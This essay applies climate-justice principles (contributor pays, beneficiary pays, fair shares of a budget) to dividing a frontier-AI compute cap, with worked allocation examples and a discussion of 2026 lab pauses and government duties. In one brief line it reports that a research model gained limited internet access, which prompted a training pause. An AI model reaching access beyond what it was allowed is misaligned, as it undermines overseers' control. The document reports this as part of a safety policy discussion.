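Even a company that was right to stay in the race might owe something for the danger it created. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker did the right thing but should still pay the owner for the furniture. A careful lab could likewise have been right to build a dangerous system and still owe other people a contribution to the precautions they now need. Although the race explains why the lab didn't stop by itself, it doesn't explain why others should bear the burden of those precautions once a cap binds everyone and ends the race.

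### The pauses of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

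The AI Futures Project's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic didn't stop its other research.

This estimate covers a company that carried on with most of its work, so it doesn't show that stopping is useless, or what would happen if a leading lab stopped everything. If the race excuse were right, the delay would have failed because rivals filled the gap, but it failed for a different reason.

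The delay is evidence that companies have a choice despite competition, since a leading company decided to give up six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These companies might have been able to slow down in earlier years too, though that is less clear. RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic was able to delay because Chinese companies had started to fall behind.

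Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of these proposals. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research would continue with the best model already in use. If American companies are only a few months apart, none of them could pause for a year alone without losing its place. So the race is a fairly good excuse for not stopping for a year, but a poor one for not doing more of what Anthropic did in November.

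The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had earlier complained that Amodei's plan amounted to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison works best if the driver is alone on the road. Anthropic would say that other cars are heading for the same edge and that everyone goes over if one of them does.

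### Anthropic and its critics

Anthropic has been the clearest about the danger, so its conduct gets the most scrutiny. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026 calls it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do.

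Amodei says his strategy is a "Race to the Top" rather than a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, so that other companies copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. If this works, it is a better defence than the race excuse, because it would reduce everyone's risk. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the reduction would have to outweigh the acceleration he admits to.

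He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Without a binding commitment, outsiders have to trust the company to recognise that moment, when stopping would cost it a fortune. The abandoned commitments matter because they would have given outsiders something to hold Anthropic to.

Lifland sets a stricter condition for continuing. He would have AI research pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then have the two countries try very hard to agree on a slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This seems the right test of a race excuse, because someone who says they can't stop until others do should have made a serious effort to get everyone to stop.

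By that standard the companies' record is mixed. Amodei has called for regulation since at least 2023, and *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. But the letter doesn't commit any of its signatories to slowing down, and it appeared eleven years after Altman's warning. A company that had spent those years asking for a binding limit would have a much better excuse than one that asked only after it had become a leader.

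### What governments owed

Companies can also say in their defence that some kinds of coordination between competitors may be illegal without government support. Governments can change the law and bind every company in their territory at once. If companies are partly excused because only governments could end the race, part of the responsibility passes to the governments that did not end it.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty partly on human rights law, which requires states to protect the right to life, and partly on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. It holds that states shouldn't postpone preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. The precautionary principle is the weak point of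 the argument, since lawyers still disagree about exactly what it requires. A state could accept the principle and say that it has met its duty by funding research or monitoring companies.

Governments can't easily claim ignorance either. Britain's deputy prime minister warned the UN General Assembly about extinction from AI in September 2023, and the UN Secretary-General spoke of an existential threat at Davos the following January. Little regulation of that threat followed. According to Druzin and colleagues, President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with problems such as fraud and disinformation, and the Trump administration revoked it. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI but doesn't directly address extinction.

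In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei offers a partial explanation, which is that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, whereas AI went in four years from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Slowness might excuse a government for passing a law late or getting the details wrong, but it is a weaker excuse for revoking or vetoing rules that had already been written.

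The United States and China could also use the race as an excuse, saying that neither could safely stop without the other. But while dozens of companies would have to trust one another, these two governments could slow most frontier development by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between them would hold for a couple of years even without worldwide enforcement, until the next closest country caught up. That is about as long as Amodei says alignment research needs. Each government can blame the other for the lack of a deal only if it made a serious offer itself.

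If the legal duty exists, it applies to every state, including those with no AI industry. Brazil or Kenya could support a treaty and regulate companies at home, but neither can order OpenAI or DeepSeek to stop a training run. The United States and China can, so they bear more responsibility for failing to regulate.

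## From bearing a cost to receiving a smaller share

Under the contributor-pays principle, the leading states and labs may owe part of the cost of dealing with frontier AI risk. But negotiators who agree on a compute cap have to divide permissions to hold or use compute. The last premise of the argument for smaller shares links owing part of that cost to receiving fewer of those permissions.

Climate philosophers often treat costs and permissions as separate questions. In *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, Caney asks who should bear the burdens of climate policy, and notes the further question of who may emit the remaining greenhouse gases. Some philosophers would share emission rights equally, some would use them to help the poorest people develop, and some would base them on past emissions. Someone who thinks polluters should pay for sea walls could consistently accept any of these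 answers.

### Cutting 100 units to 60

Suppose country A holds 70 units of compute, country B holds 15, and all other countries together hold 15. They agree on a total cap of 60 units, so they must give up 40. If each country's contribution to the risk is proportional to its holdings, A gives up 70% of the 40 units, which is 28, while B gives up 6 and the others together give up 6. That leaves A with 42 units, B with 9 and the others with 9. A has borne most of the burden, as the principle requires, but it still has 70% of the world's compute.

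Now suppose A contributed 75% of the risk, B 20% and the others 5%. They give up 30, 8 and 2 units, which leaves them with 40, 7 and 13. A's share of the total falls slightly, to 67%. B loses the largest fraction of what it had, 53%, compared with 43% for A and 13% for the others, even though the rule was meant for the leader, A. B could be a country whose companies built powerful models with few chips and released the weights, so its contribution to the risk was large for its size.

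The general formula is:

s = (h − k × c) / (1 − k)

Here h is a country's fraction of present compute, c is its fraction of the total contribution, k is the fraction of all compute that the cap removes, and s is the country's share of what remains. If c equals h, s also equals h, however strict the cap is. So the contributor-pays principle gives the leader a smaller share only if its fraction of the contribution is larger than its fraction of present compute, or if negotiators measure the burden from some baseline other than present holdings.

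The leader's share can even grow. If A contributed 60% of the risk, B 25% and the others 15%, A would keep 46 of the 60 units, or 77%. The American share would rise in a similar way if negotiators measured contribution by notable models or highly cited papers, which are spread more evenly across countries than chips are, and China would lose heavily. If they counted chips instead, each country's share of contribution would equal its share of holdings, and nobody's share would change.

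A stricter cap widens any gap between contribution and holdings. With contributions of 75%, 20% and 5% and a cap of 25 units, A would keep 13.75 units and B would keep none. A lower cap would make B's allowance negative.

Under the contributor-pays principle, each party's charge is proportional to its contribution. A defender of smaller shares could make the charge rise faster than the contribution, as a progressive income tax rises faster than income, but this would need a separate justification, such as the idea that large actors can bear larger losses.

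### Choosing the baseline

If we start from present holdings and count any cut to A's 70 units as a sacrifice, we assume that A is entitled to them. Someone who returns a bicycle they had no right to hasn't made a sacrifice. A critic could say the same about A giving up compute it acquired by racing ahead.

Negotiators could start from equal amounts per person instead. Suppose A has 5% of the world's people, B 15% and the others 80%. Equal shares per person of the original 100 units would be 5, 15 and 80. If negotiators then deducted the 40 units according to contributions of 75%, 20% and 5%, A would end up with minus 25 units, B with 7 and the others with 78. A would have to buy permits for 25 units before it could run any chips. Negotiators could also divide the 60 units equally per person and ignore contribution, which would give A 3 units, B 9 and the others 48.

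| Baseline | Contributions of A, B and others | A | B | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 70%, 15%, 15% | 42 | 9 | 9 |
| Present holdings | 75%, 20%, 5% | 40 | 7 | 13 |
| Present holdings | 60%, 25%, 15% | 46 | 5 | 9 |
| Equal per person, before the cut | 70%, 15%, 15% | −23 | 9 | 74 |
| Equal per person, before the cut | 75%, 20%, 5% | −25 | 7 | 78 |
| Equal per person, after the cut | not counted | 3 | 9 | 48 |

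The baseline matters far more than contribution here. Raising A's contribution from 70% to 75% reduces its allocation by 2 units, while changing the baseline from present holdings to equal amounts per person reduces it by 65. The contributor-pays principle doesn't determine which baseline negotiators should use. If they choose equal amounts per person, A gets very little even if it contributed nothing to the risk, so the belief in equal claims justifies most of the reduction.

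Equal claims are more plausible for permissions, even if they are implausible for chips. If the world can safely run only 60 units, nobody created that limit, and buying 70 units of chips doesn't entitle A to most of the 60, just as buying a fleet of trawlers doesn't entitle the owner to most of a fishing quota. Still, A bought its chips legally and expected to use them, which may be a reason to phase in the change or compensate A for part of the loss.

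The AI Futures Project's Plan A also caps the number of robots, which would create a similar dispute. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan on LessWrong, points out that a per-person limit would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on current numbers. The reviewer sees no natural compromise. With compute, the two countries would presumably swap positions, because the United States has most of the chips. If a treaty capped both robots and compute using the same baseline, each country would gain on one and lose on the other.

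A cap can also be higher than the total compute everyone holds today, as Plan A's is. If the cap in the example were 120 units, all the countries could keep what they had, so there would be no cost to divide when measured from present holdings. They would lose only relative to what each would have built without the cap. Estimating that loss requires forecasts, and a company that expected its allowance to depend on its growth plans would have a reason to overstate them.

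### Whether past compute has used up a budget

One argument in climate ethics supports smaller shares without inferring them from a duty to bear costs. The atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before warming passes a given level, so whatever one country emits leaves less for the others. E-International Relations cites the UN climate panel's 2021 estimate that, for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, people could emit only 500 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards. Emissions in 2020 reduced this to 460 billion.

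McLaughlin (2024), in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, sets out the reasoning behind many versions of this argument and calls it the Fair Share View. On this view, people may use only so much of a resource, and each party has a fair share of that amount. A party that exceeds its share is liable for at least some of the costs of the overuse. A country that has already used its fair share of emissions would have little or nothing left to claim.

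The philosopher Steve Vanderheiden disagrees. According to Caney, Vanderheiden thinks that past emissions can create a duty to compensate people for harm, but that dividing the remaining budget is only a question of what would be fair from now on. Caney answers with Shue's point that past emissions both warmed the planet and used up a common resource that other people could have used.

One worry about this reply is that it seems unfair to make a country pay for sea walls because of its past emissions and also take away its emission rights for the same emissions. Caney imagines a party that may emit 100 units over ten years but emits 150. The first 100 units used up its quota, so it has nothing to carry forward, whereas it would have had 20 units left if it had emitted only 80. It should help pay for adaptation because of the other 50 units, which exceeded its quota, so no unit is counted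 twice.

The argument requires a definite fair share, and Blomfield (2016), in *Historical Use of the Climate Sink*, doubts that there was one in the past. Forests absorb much of the carbon dioxide, and some countries preserved theirs while others cut them down. Emissions are also only a means to things like energy and food, which a country with good rivers for hydropower can produce with fewer emissions. Governments could settle future shares through a fair political process that considers these differences, but they had no such process in the nineteenth century.

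McLaughlin replies to similar doubts that without fair shares nobody could say that the early industrial countries overused the atmosphere. That they did is a central conviction in debates about climate justice, and McLaughlin counts the ability to identify overuse as a reason for a rule of equal shares. It is a good reason to want such a rule, but it will not persuade people who never accepted that anyone overused the atmosphere.

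None of these philosophers discusses compute, and the argument is hard to apply to it. A chip that ran at full speed all last year can do the same this year. Its past operations don't reduce anyone's present allowance, and under a cap on operations per year, every country's allowance would reset each January.

Past research does have a lasting effect, however. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI lab whose compute builds up both capability and knowledge about safety. Capability moves from a starting point towards a fixed endpoint, and part of the danger comes with every step, regardless of how fast the lab moves. One could therefore say that the leaders have used up most of the safe distance between early systems and dangerous ones. Newcomers now have to accept a strict cap that nobody would have needed ten years ago.

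This is the closest counterpart to a used-up carbon budget, except that the better algorithms that force a lower limit also make each unit of compute more useful. Suppose a dangerous system takes 900 units to train, and better algorithms reduce this to 300. Regulators then have to cut everyone's limit by two-thirds, but a newcomer with the better algorithms can still build a system as capable as before. Britain's emissions, by contrast, shrank the carbon budget left for Kenya without a matching increase in what Kenya can do with each tonne.

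If the leader keeps its algorithms secret, the newcomer does lose out, because its limit falls to 300 units while its methods still need 900. Regulators could avoid this by measuring effective compute, as Trout's insurance scheme would, so that only the lab with the better algorithms gets fewer operations. The leader would then get a smaller allowance because it can do more with each operation now, regardless of its past actions.

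Stocks of chips might also use up a limited capacity. The LessWrong review of Plan A discusses Tom Davidson's worry that compute accumulated during an agreement could act as "dry tinder", making the race faster and more dangerous if the agreement broke down than if it had never existed. The reviewer isn't convinced, partly because researchers would know more by then about how to align AI. If Davidson is right, the world can safely hold only so many chips, and A's chips take up most of the room. But A can free that room by scrapping chips or handing them over, whereas nobody can hand over the carbon dioxide they emitted in 1950, so this is an objection to what A holds now.

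Caney's answer to the worry about burdening someone twice also requires a used-up budget, which compute doesn't have. Nobody had a compute quota in 2023, so negotiators can't assign part of A's training to a quota and charge money for the rest. If A paid into a safety fund because of its past training runs and also lost permits because of them, it would be burdened twice for the same runs.

### Paying with money

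In the example, the contributors could bear their full burden without any change in shares. Suppose every country cuts its compute by 40%, which leaves A with 42 units, B with 9 and the others with 9, and suppose a unit is worth $1 billion to whoever gives it up. With contributions of 75%, 20% and 5%, A should bear the loss of 30 units but has lost only 28, so it owes $2 billion. B should bear the loss of 8 but has lost only 6, so it also owes $2 billion. The others should bear the loss of 2 but have lost 6, so they should receive $4 billion. After these payments everyone has borne what the contributor-pays principle requires, and A still has 70% of the compute.

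Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons for taxing AI: to make companies account for the harm they cause, to redistribute costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. Permit auctions, another way for governments to collect money from AI companies, would serve the first purpose. If the permits in the example cost $1 billion each, A would pay $42 billion for its 42 units and would have a reason to use less.

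Giving permits away would instead make A richer. Once a cap makes compute scarce, permission to use it becomes valuable, and A would receive permits worth $42 billion for free. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a critic of the plan, complaining of "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because a government has limited supply. Plan A limits the US to 80 million robots in 2032 and a robot permit costs around $200,000, so permits for all of them would be worth $16 trillion at that price. Free permits based on past use would let the leading labs profit from a cap that their own conduct helped to make necessary. That is a strong argument for auctions, even for someone who doesn't think the labs should have less compute.

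An auction charges for future use, so it doesn't settle any debt for the past. A levy to fund verification could settle some of that debt. Inspectors, chip tracking and independent tests are precautions against frontier AI risk, and they cost money, so the contributor-pays principle applies to them directly. If verification cost $2 billion a year, A would pay $1.5 billion, B $400 million and the others $100 million. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar arrangement, in which frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Pooling the money matters because an assessor funded by a single company may hesitate to criticise it.

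The size of each contribution to such a fund would still be controversial. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a dispute over whether careful countries should pay for nuclear accidents caused by mismanagement elsewhere, and whether countries with little or no nuclear industry should be liable for accidents at larger and riskier plants abroad. Countries without an AI industry could make the same complaint if every country paid the same levy for AI verification.

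Some proposals for redistribution are based on past conduct. A US Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public fund. The bill's text, published by Senator Sanders's office, says that companies used the work of writers, artists, teachers and others without permission or compensation. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes an AI tax as corrective justice for the labour and data that companies took. These charges are for using people's work rather than for creating a danger, but they show how a company could be charged for past conduct without reducing its compute.

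Money has practical advantages too. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to pay taxes and governments know how to collect them. Money is also more useful than a compute permit to a country with few data centres. But companies can move to places with lower taxes, and they may pass the cost on to customers who contributed nothing to the risk.

### When countries can trade permits

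If countries can trade permits, receiving a smaller share is much like paying money. Suppose a treaty gives A 40 permits, B 7 and the others 13, and lets countries trade them at $1 billion each. If the others want to use only 9, they can sell 2 to A and 2 to B. A then uses 42 permits, B uses 9 and the others use 9, and A and B have each paid $2 billion. An equal percentage cut followed by payments in money would have the same result.

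The same can happen with much larger differences. If the treaty divides the 60 permits equally per person, A gets 3 and can buy 39 more from the others for $39 billion. If the treaty's administrators instead auction all the permits at the same price and return the revenue equally per person, A pays $42 billion and gets back $3 billion, so it again has 42 units and is $39 billion poorer. In both cases, the division of permits or revenue determines who pays, but how much each buyer computes depends on its demand. Christoph counts this as an advantage of tradable permits, because compute goes to the uses that people value most.

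These figures assume that buyers want the same amount of compute whatever its price, and that the others are willing to sell. A country might refuse to sell to a military rival at any price. Permit owners also need chips. With 48 permits and only 15 units of chips, the others would have to buy hardware, rent it from A or sell most of their permits. If A couldn't buy their permits or rent out its chips, it would have to leave 67 of its 70 units idle while other countries built new data centres.

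Negotiators who want A to have less compute would therefore have to restrict trade, for example by letting A buy no more than 5 extra permits. They may have good reason to, because compute can bring military and political power, and a country that is paid every year but depends on A's systems may not consider money an adequate substitute. But this is a reason to spread power more evenly in future, and it would apply equally if A had contributed nothing to the risk and had bought all its chips last week.

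### Effects on safety research and careless rivals

The leading labs do much of the AI safety research, so a smaller share of compute might reduce that research too. In Gan's model, a frontier lab starts by putting 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. If all of A's 70 units belonged to such labs, 3.5 units would go to safety research. A cut to 40 units would reduce that to 2 if the proportions stayed the same.

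But the labs could keep safety research at 3.5 units by giving it 8.75% of the smaller total. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for transparent safety research, and that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over four years. If A's labs devoted 20% of their 40 units to safety, safety research would get 8 units, more than twice as much as before the cap.

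How labs divide their compute may matter a great deal. In Gan's scenario, a lab that takes compute from customers and spends much of it on safety early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid progress. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates of the real risk. But they suggest that a treaty that reduced the leaders' compute and ignored how they used it could miss much of the possible benefit.

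A smaller share also doesn't guarantee that a lab slows down. A's labs could keep all 35 units of capability research and all 3.5 units of safety research, and leave their customers with 1.5 units instead of 31.5. They would lose most of their revenue, but capability research could continue at its old pace for a while. Bornstein and Bedi would encourage something like this, since they propose capping only the compute that companies use to serve customers and think a blanket cap would harm research. A rule that left capability research untouched would be a poor way to reduce catastrophic risk, though that isn't their aim.

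If the labs instead cut every use of compute by the same proportion, capability research would fall from 35 units to 20. In Gan's numerical scenario, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so the labs would advance at about 76% of their former speed. Safety researchers would then have more time before each new level of capability arrived. The model may overstate this benefit because it assumes that safety learning depends on the fraction of compute a lab gives to safety. If the absolute amount matters, safety research would slow too.

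Inspectors would also have trouble enforcing a minimum for safety research, which Gan notes is hard to tell apart from capability research. A lab could relabel ordinary research to meet the minimum. Requiring labs to publish the work they count as safety research would make this harder, though some of it may be too dangerous to publish.

A careless rival is a more serious problem. With contributions of 75%, 20% and 5%, the other countries' share of the total rises from 15% to 22%, because they contributed little before the cap. If most of their compute belongs to one careless company, negotiators would have moved permits from experienced labs to a dangerous newcomer. The newcomer would still be well behind, with 13 units to A's 40, and the cap would prevent it from catching up simply by buying more chips. But under equal shares per person without trading, it could have up to 48 units to A's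 3 and would almost certainly take the lead.

A treaty can address carelessness directly. If Christoph's multipliers required the careless company to hold 2 permits per unit, its 13 permits would allow only 6.5 units. Negotiators could therefore limit companies' compute for past contributions and for present carelessness separately. Relying on past contributions alone would favour every company too new to have a record.

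### Charging for what has already happened

If a smaller share is meant to change behaviour, basing it on past conduct seems pointless, because nobody can deter a training run that took place in 2024.

One reply is that the contributor-pays principle has purposes besides deterrence. When a court orders a driver to pay for a garden wall he has knocked down, the payment comes too late to save the wall, but the owner still shouldn't have to pay for it. This reasoning also supports making A pay for precautions, preferably in money. The owner needs the wall repaired, and taking away the driver's car wouldn't help with that.

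Companies also respond to the rules they expect. Suppose A expects a cap of 60 units to be divided in proportion to existing holdings, and buys 10 more units before the treaty takes effect. The world then has 110 units, and A's 80 units entitle it to 43.6 units under the cap, up from 42. Rules that reward existing holdings give everyone a reason to buy chips while the talks continue, which makes the danger worse. A contributor-pays rule has the same effect if it starts from existing holdings and measures contribution by counting chips.

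Negotiators could prevent this by fixing the baseline at an earlier date and announcing that later growth will count against a country. Suppose they fix A's allowance at 42 units and deduct half a unit for every unit it adds after the announcement. If A adds 10 units, its allowance falls to 37. This gives A a reason to hold back before any treaty exists. Because the total is fixed, the 5 units A loses go to other countries, which gives them a reason to look for chips that A has hidden. Friedman hopes that making rival companies share liability would have a similar effect. But countries could also gain by exaggerating what their rivals have done.

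A company is likely to hold back only if it believes the threat. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that the treaty will ever take effect, adding 10 units reduces its expected future allowance by one unit, a small loss compared with the advantage of having the 10 units now. A might also decide that lobbying against the treaty is cheaper than slowing down. And if A expects to lose the same amount whatever it does from now on, it has no reason to change its behaviour.

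National laws could make the threat more believable, because a single government can pass and enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, for instance, would warn developers of their liability in advance. A government could also start collecting a levy on new frontier training without waiting for other countries to agree on a cap.

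## Asking those who benefited to pay

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, a bank that grew rich by using frontier AI would bear some of the burden, even if it never trained a model. If negotiators divided a compute cap this way, the burden would fall on many more companies and countries, including some that have hardly any compute.

### Innocent people with wrongful gains

Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, describe a law firm whose senior members make it systematically harder for women to win promotion. Some men get promotions they wouldn't otherwise have got, and others have a better chance than they should. These men may know nothing about the discrimination and have done nothing to cause it. Barry and Kirby think the men should still give up their gains, which should go to the women.

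Luck egalitarians, who think it is in one way bad for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck, would also ask the men to give up their gains. But on their view, the gains could go to anyone who had been unlucky, such as a stranger with a rare disease. Barry and Kirby think this overlooks the women's special claim.

There are several arguments for the principle that those who benefited should pay. Keeping the proceeds of a wrong resembles keeping goods that someone else stole. Butt argues that people undermine their condemnation of an injustice if they refuse to help undo it because they profited from it. Keeping the gains can also prolong the victims' loss. Finally, the principle covers people whom the contributor-pays principle may miss. One driver's emissions arguably make no difference to the climate, but a great many people have clearly gained from emissions.

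### Page's two versions

Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, defended a version that doesn't require a wrongdoer, borrowing from the law of unjust enrichment. Under that law, someone who receives a bank payment by mistake must return it even though they did nothing wrong. Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, lists three reasons Page gave for treating the gains from fossil fuels as unjust. Rich states had accidentally trespassed on the atmosphere, which belongs to everyone. They had left poorer states to choose between limiting their own development and harming future generations. By keeping the gains, they would also condone the harm. A state would pay until it had given up its gains or the harm was put right, but never so much that it suffered great hardship.

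Page (2024), in *Benefiting at the Expense of Climate Change*, takes back part of this. If you heat your flat, you also warm the flat above, but your neighbour doesn't owe you anything. In law, a defect in the transfer, such as a mistake, distinguishes unjust gains from harmless "by-benefits" like this. Page no longer finds such a defect in the profits from fossil fuels and relies on wrongdoing instead. Large states and corporations kept profiting from excess emissions after they understood climate change, much like someone who sells off the dwindling water of a public lake that others depend on.

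This brings Page closer to Butt and to Barry and Kirby, who base the duty on benefiting from injustice. But Barry and Kirby don't think anyone has to be at fault. In another of their examples, villagers upstream catch many fish and store them in snow, with no reason to think the river could run out of fish. When it does, the village downstream goes hungry. The upstream villagers are blameless, but they should share the stored fish, and so should any descendants who inherit it.

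### Gains that people didn't choose or can't measure

Nobody chooses to be born in an industrial country, so it may seem unfair to charge people for the advantages. Neumayer answered that people readily accept these advantages. Butt, in *The Polluter Pays*, thinks this answer is mistaken and unnecessary, because the duty comes from benefiting, whether or not anyone accepted the benefit. Butt endorses a limit proposed by the philosopher Axel Gosseries, under which people pay only until they no longer benefit. On this view, a customer whose bank uses AI to catch fraud might owe the value of the better protection, but no more.

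Working out that value is harder. Caney compares how well off people are with how well off they would otherwise have been. Barry and Kirby object to this test by pointing to white-owned businesses in South Africa that said they would have done better without apartheid. Even if that was true, these businesses profited from it and seem to owe something for it. Barry and Kirby therefore add a second sense of benefit, in which a process benefits people if it puts them in a good state, even if they would have been better off without it. Butt prefers to compare the real world with one in which everyone had treated each other justly.

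These tests can give very different figures for the same person's benefit. Suppose an investor made $20 million from AI shares and would have made $8 million from other shares. Under Caney's test the benefit is $12 million, while under the second sense of benefit it could be the whole $20 million. Butt's test would require an estimate of what AI shares would have earned if the developers had treated everyone justly, perhaps by paying for the risks they imposed. As with measures of contribution, each party would favour the test that gave it the smallest figure.

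### Beneficiaries who would not otherwise exist

A person's existence depends on exactly when their parents conceived them, and the industrial revolution changed so many lives that, without it, different people would be alive today. Caney concludes that industrialisation can't have made anyone now alive better off, because without it they wouldn't have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

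Butt replies that the same reasoning would undermine claims for harm. A company's pollution might cause physical defects in two children, one conceived just before the pollution began and the other just after. If the pollution affected when the second child was conceived, only the first could say it had made them worse off. Few people would accept that only the first deserves compensation. Barry and Kirby answer that their second sense of benefit doesn't depend on what would otherwise have happened, and that the problem doesn't arise for gains people receive during their own lifetimes.

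That last answer is enough for AI for now, since nearly everyone who has gained from frontier AI was alive before it existed. The problem could return if a treaty still required payments in 2100, though states and companies could have existed the whole time.

### Whether the principle adds anything

Heyward accepts that benefiting from injustice can create duties but doubts that climate ethics needs a separate principle for them. Caney and Bell use benefit to limit what blameless polluters owe. Heyward replies that someone who has accidentally hurt another person should do what they reasonably can to help, whether or not they gained from the accident, and that the limit should therefore be their ability to pay.

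Another philosopher, Christian Baatz, would ask beneficiaries to pay only after polluters have paid what they can. Heyward questions this order, arguing that if people aren't entitled to their gains, they should give them up whatever the polluters do.

Page's 2012 version gives benefit the main role, partly because nobody can trace one state's losses to another state's emissions. But Page also argued that rich states had gained at poor states' expense. According to Heyward, "expense" means damage from a changing climate in the first argument and lost chances to develop in the second. If it means damage, the beneficiary-pays principle also requires tracing losses to emissions. The contributor-pays principle can account for lost chances too, by counting emissions. Heyward concludes that benefit should either have equal standing with contribution or be dropped as a principle.

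García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, questions the usual reasons for charging those who benefited from emissions instead of those who emitted. One reason is that scientists may be unable to show that emissions caused a particular flood. But beneficiaries are supposed to pay for the flood because the same emissions produced both their wealth and the damage, so someone still has to prove that link. Another reason is that early emitters didn't know their emissions were harmful. If the objection to charging them is that they couldn't have expected to pay, beneficiaries who planned their lives around inherited wealth can make the same objection.

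*Dos principios retrospectivos de justicia climática* (2019) argues, more optimistically, that properly combining the two principles can solve their main problems. Barry and Kirby suggest one combination, in which beneficiaries would bear the burden of emissions from before anyone now alive was born, and contributors the burden of later ones. Applied to AI, this rule would place no burden on beneficiaries, since no frontier models existed that long ago.

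García-Portela's first point also applies to AI. Many useful AI systems, such as spam filters, carry no serious risk of catastrophe, so negotiators would have to work out which gains came from dangerous systems. The point about expectations is weaker for AI. García-Portela says its force depends on how long people enjoyed the benefits before they learned of the harm. Industrial countries built much of their infrastructure before they knew about climate change, whereas most of the gains from frontier AI came after the public warnings of 2023.

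### If developing AI was not unjust

AI developers haven't used up anything like Page's lake. If they did something unjust, it was most plausibly exposing other people to a serious danger without getting their consent or paying them.

None of these philosophers discusses this case, but the law of wrongful enrichment, which Page also examines, would suit it quite well because it doesn't require a loss. If someone uses your property without permission to make money, you may be able to claim the profit even if they did no damage. Similarly, a developer that made $5 billion from a system that endangered the public might owe that money even if no catastrophe followed. This argument only works if imposing the risk was wrong, which is easier to argue for a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone than for a one-in-a-billion chance.

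If developing AI was not unjust, the bank's gains look more like the heat that rises to the flat above. The fishing villages example doesn't support charging the bank, because the downstream villagers are hungry, while the bank's use of AI doesn't leave anyone without something they need. There could still be a case for asking the bank to help pay for inspections, just as airline passengers help pay for airport security. The bank would be paying to continue using AI, so nobody would need to show that anyone's past gains were tainted.

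Even if the developers did act unjustly, many of those who gained from it would have a defence. Page takes two defences from private law, under which people may owe nothing if they paid fair value for what they received, or if they relied on a gain in good faith and no longer have it. A subscriber who pays the market price for a chatbot could use the fair-value defence, and so could a cloud company that rents out chips at the market rate. Page observes that later beneficiaries in a long chain of transactions can use this defence more easily. The labs at the start of the chain would find it hardest to use, and they already owe something under the contributor-pays principle.

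### Who has gained from frontier AI

More than a billion people use AI, so its benefits reach far beyond the companies that build it. Financial gain is the easiest benefit to trace, but spending and investment are poor measures of it. Anthropic's spending on compute, for example, is a cost to Anthropic and revenue for its suppliers. Nvidia can profit from selling chips whichever lab is ahead. Private investment in AI is only the money investors risked. If a treaty counted it as a benefit, investors would be charged even when their companies failed and they gained nothing.

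Countries that host AI companies gain through taxes, jobs and influence over the technology. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) models what share of AI income governments can collect. If the American public sector captures about 15%, roughly the paper's starting assumption, it collects $15 billion of every $100 billion that AI earns for its owners. A treaty that charged the United States for the full $100 billion would bill the government for money that mostly belongs to shareholders, though the government could raise taxes to collect more of it.

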